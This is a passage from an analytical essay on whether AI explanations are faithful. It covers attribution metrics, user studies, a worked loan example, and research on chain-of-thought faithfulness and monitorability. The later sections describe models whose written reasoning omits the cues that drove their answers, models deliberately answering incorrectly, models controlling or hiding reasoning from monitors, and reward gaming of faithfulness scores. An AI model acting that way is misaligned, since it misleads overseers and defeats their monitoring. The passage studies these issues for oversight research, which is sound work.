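The consistency measure looks more promising because it uses the model's internal attention weights. The tester trains the same type of model twice from different random starting points, then calculates two distances for each text: one between the two models' attention weights and one between their explanations. The score is the rank correlation between these distances over all the texts. In a companion study, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, Mersha, Yigezu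 and colleagues (2025) describe consistency as examining how well explanations align with the model's attention patterns.

An attention map is almost certain to pass because, when the explanation is the attention weights, the two distances are the same number and their correlation is 1. Attention scored 0.9999 for every model on both datasets. For other methods, the score depends on attention being a good standard, which Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models make doubtful. Grad-CAM's score of −0.97 is strange because it means that its maps differed least on the texts where the two models' attention differed most, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong.

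Contrastivity measures how much the explanations for two classes differ. It turns the importance of each word into a share and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) ), where P and Q are the shares for the two classes. This detects a weakness of attention maps, which are the same whichever class the user asks about. But a model with only two classes often uses the same evidence for both. In the loan model, if the score for refusal is 1 minus the score for approval, the Shapley values for refusal are −0.25, −0.20 and −0.20. Without the signs, the shares are identical to those for approval, so a correct pair of explanations gets a contrastivity of zero, which is lower than the score for words picked at random for each class.

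None of the four measures tests faithfulness. A comprehensiveness score on the same 100 reviews would have been better evidence of whether the words LIME picked drove the output. Some evidence of that kind favours LIME, which found a single planted marker in BERT almost every time. But Pereira and colleagues gave it the lowest faithfulness score of three methods on tabular data.

### What happens when people use explanations

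Jacovi and Goldberg warn that testing whether explanations help people with a task, like asking people to rate them, can fail to show whether the explanations are accurate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no task, someone who accepts the answer when the highlights look sensible and reverses it when they don't would always be right, however poor the model is, even though every explanation is false. No real system would detect its own errors so reliably, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct answers will help users a little.

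In a stricter test, people predict the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called forward simulation, in which people see only the input and the explanation. Such a test can catch an explanation that leads to wrong predictions, as the Shapley value does for the loan model. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50, and someone has to predict the decision if the applicant loses the good income. Subtracting income's Shapley value from the score gives 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, so they would predict approval. The actual score is 0.35, a refusal. Subtracting the leave-one-out value of 0.40 instead would have given the right prediction.

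A fair simulation test is hard to design. If the model is usually right, people can predict its answers by solving the task themselves, without understanding the model. An explanation shown next to the test question may also reveal the answer, for example by colouring positive words green.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to remove these problems by balancing the model's correct and incorrect predictions and keeping the explained cases separate from the test cases. They tested five explanation methods on text and tables and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two situations. LIME helped people predict the output of models for tables, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict how editing the input would change the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

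Even experts misread these explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 who were using SHAP charts and a model that adds up one readable curve per feature. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Jacovi and Goldberg cite this work as evidence that even experts overestimate how faithful explanations are. An applicant who receives a simplified version of the same chart is unlikely to do better than people who build models for a living.

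Explanations can also make decisions worse. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people solved tasks from three datasets with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In their 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues cite similar findings and add that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the participant's cultural background. Developers who rate their own system's explanations are prone to confirmation bias.

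These studies are several years old, and newer work focuses on measuring understanding. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar at which Stumpf complained that many explanation studies still never involve people. The seminar's participants recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding separately, by asking people to rate statements such as "I understand how the model works" and to answer questions about the model. Comparing the two measures shows whether people are overconfident. The participants also advise looking at the answers to individual questions as well as the total.

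For the loan model, a useful question would be whether a good income helps an applicant with a short job tenure. A reader who had studied the values 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 would probably say yes with some confidence, but the correct answer is no. The same reader could still get a high total score by answering easier questions, such as which factor has the largest value.

How much understanding people need depends on what they do with it. *Explainability in Focus* compares a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside. An applicant mostly needs the driver's kind of knowledge, and an auditor needs the mechanic's.

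### What shortening costs

People read short explanations more easily, so most software displays only the largest attributions. If all the attributions have the same sign, a simple measure of what remains is

share reported = sum of the attributions shown / sum of all the attributions

In the loan model, an explanation that names only savings covers 0.25 / 0.65 = 38% of the difference from the reference, while one that names both savings and income covers 0.45 / 0.65 = 69%.

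The second figure is misleading. An applicant with savings and a good income but a short job tenure scores 0.35, which is only 38% of the way from 0.10 to 0.75. Adding income to the explanation raised the share credited to the named factors, but savings and income together bring the score no closer to 0.75 than savings alone. Both short versions leave out that income counts only together with tenure. An applicant who read "savings and income" might leave a long-held job for a better-paid one, and their score would then fall from 0.75 to 0.35.

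An explanation that names only the top few features omits more of the total attribution as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has 14 features and each attribution is 80% as large as the one before. The top four then account for 62% of the total. This percentage is misleading when attributions have opposite signs. If one feature adds 0.50 and another subtracts 0.40, the total is 0.10, and an explanation that names only the first feature accounts for 500% of it. In such cases, a tester should add up absolute values or report the positive and negative contributions separately.

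Some of the loss in accuracy comes from an explanation's format rather than its length. The sentence "Savings added 0.25, and a good income combined with a long job tenure added 0.40" accounts for the whole difference with two numbers and includes the joint effect. The full list of three Shapley values is no shorter and omits that effect. To write such a sentence, a lender would first have to test pairs of features to find out that income and job tenure act together.

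Larger explanations may be impossible to summarize in a sentence that is both readable and accurate. The example graph from Ameisen and colleagues still had 27 nodes after heavy pruning, too many for one sentence to cover.

### Written reasoning

A language model can put a joint effect into words, which a list of numbers can't do. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the most readable kind of explanation, and Novack's scorecard gives language models its top rating for comprehensibility. But Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does not tie the text to the computation that produces the answer, so a model can write a convincing argument and reach its answer in a different way.

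Written reasoning has no attributions to add up, so testers need another approach. The hint test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

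In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or example questions whose options were rearranged so that the right one was always A. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned the cues and instead argued for the wrong answer.

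In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

The counts need correcting because a model's answers vary from run to run even without a cue. Suppose 30 answers out of 100 change to the suggested option with the cue, and 6 change to that option when the tester repeats the question without it. Only about 24 changes are due to the cue, so if 12 texts mention it, the rate is 12/24, or 50%, rather than 12/30, or 40%. A high rate is also weaker evidence than a low one, because a text that mentions the cue may still misreport everything else, while a text that omits the cue behind its answer is clearly incomplete.

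More recent tests check whether a reader could detect the influence from the reasoning, whether or not the model admits it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a separate model as a monitor, which reads the written reasoning but not the final answer. It predicts, for example, whether a hint in a science question influenced the response, or whether the model was following an instruction to answer incorrectly on purpose. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a text could omit most of the computation and still reveal that the model planned to cheat.

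By the end of 2026, researchers expected written reasoning to become a weaker guide to how a model reaches its answers. In work for OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The first is solving problems without writing anything down, so that a model doesn't need to put the decisive steps in its text. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could allow a model to keep something out of it.

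Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, also reason better without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, can increase its control over the text it writes, and so can training on text written by other models. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is worrying because the difficulty comes partly from the same improvements that make models more capable.

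Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of leading models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had more encouraging results in March 2026. It found little control of this kind in any of the leading reasoning models. The two findings are compatible, since the ability can be low and still be growing.

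Neither ability measures monitorability directly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test the researchers chose. A model that can hide its reasoning when asked may not do so otherwise, but a reader who has only the text can't tell whether it did.

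### Building the explanation into the model

One response is to train models that are easier to explain, rather than try to explain finished ones. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training look for a structure that the training never created. Their model, Steerling-8B, computes each word's score as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts plus a remainder. In their experiments, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computing power. By their own measures, larger models were also easier to interpret.

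Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into causal and semantic parts, and a readable explanation can be inaccurate in either. An attribution is causally faithful if its numbers correctly predict the effect of changing a concept and if training has prepared the model for such changes. It is semantically faithful if the label describes what the concept contains and if the labelled concepts cover enough of the output.

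In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. If a hiring model used this concept, the attribution could exactly predict the effect of removing "sports" and so pass the causal part of the test. A recruiter would read that an interest in sports had counted in an applicant's favour and would not suspect that gender had.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" in the same way as any other claim. Researchers once described attention as inherently interpretable. The case for Steerling-8B is much stronger, because its final step is a sum and a tester can change one term at a time. But Madsen and colleagues guarantee only particular kinds of attribution, and they say that this does not make the whole model understandable.

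### Training for faithful explanations

Developers could instead reward a model for accurate explanations. They would need a score to use as the reward, but the available scores give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops methods for measuring and improving faithfulness, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Different tests rely on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

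If a model were trained on the hint test and rewarded for mentioning cues, it could learn to mention every cue, including those that had no effect on its answer. Its score would rise to 100% while its explanations became less accurate. A developer could reduce this risk by also penalising mentions of cues that did not change the answer, and by reserving some types of cue for the final test.

Chen and colleagues found that training models for correct answers made them mention hints more often at first, but the improvement levelled off well before they did so reliably.

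### Using an imperfect explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't fully faithful. A method that works well on film reviews but badly on question answering is still useful for film reviews, as long as someone has measured the difference.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in his contribution to *Explainability in Focus*, where he treats an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe how the model reached it. In his group's work, a language model writes out a chain of facts and inferences, and the system then queries the model to check that it confirms each one. If the conclusion is wrong, a user can look for the faulty fact or inference and correct it. Clark calls such an explanation "faithful", but it reflects the model's answers to those queries, which may not match how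 the model reached its conclusion.

This is reasonable when the reader can check the argument. A mathematician who receives a valid proof does not need to know how the model found it. But the law requires a lender to give a rejected loan applicant its actual reasons. A sound argument that the lender could have refused on other grounds would not satisfy that requirement.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning, even though some misbehaviour will escape notice. It asks developers to use this monitoring alongside other safety methods and to consider how their design decisions affect it. The case for this is strong as long as overseers don't treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of good behaviour. If a model writes that it will falsify a test result, an overseer has good reason to step in, but the overseer still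 has to check the result when the model writes nothing of the kind.
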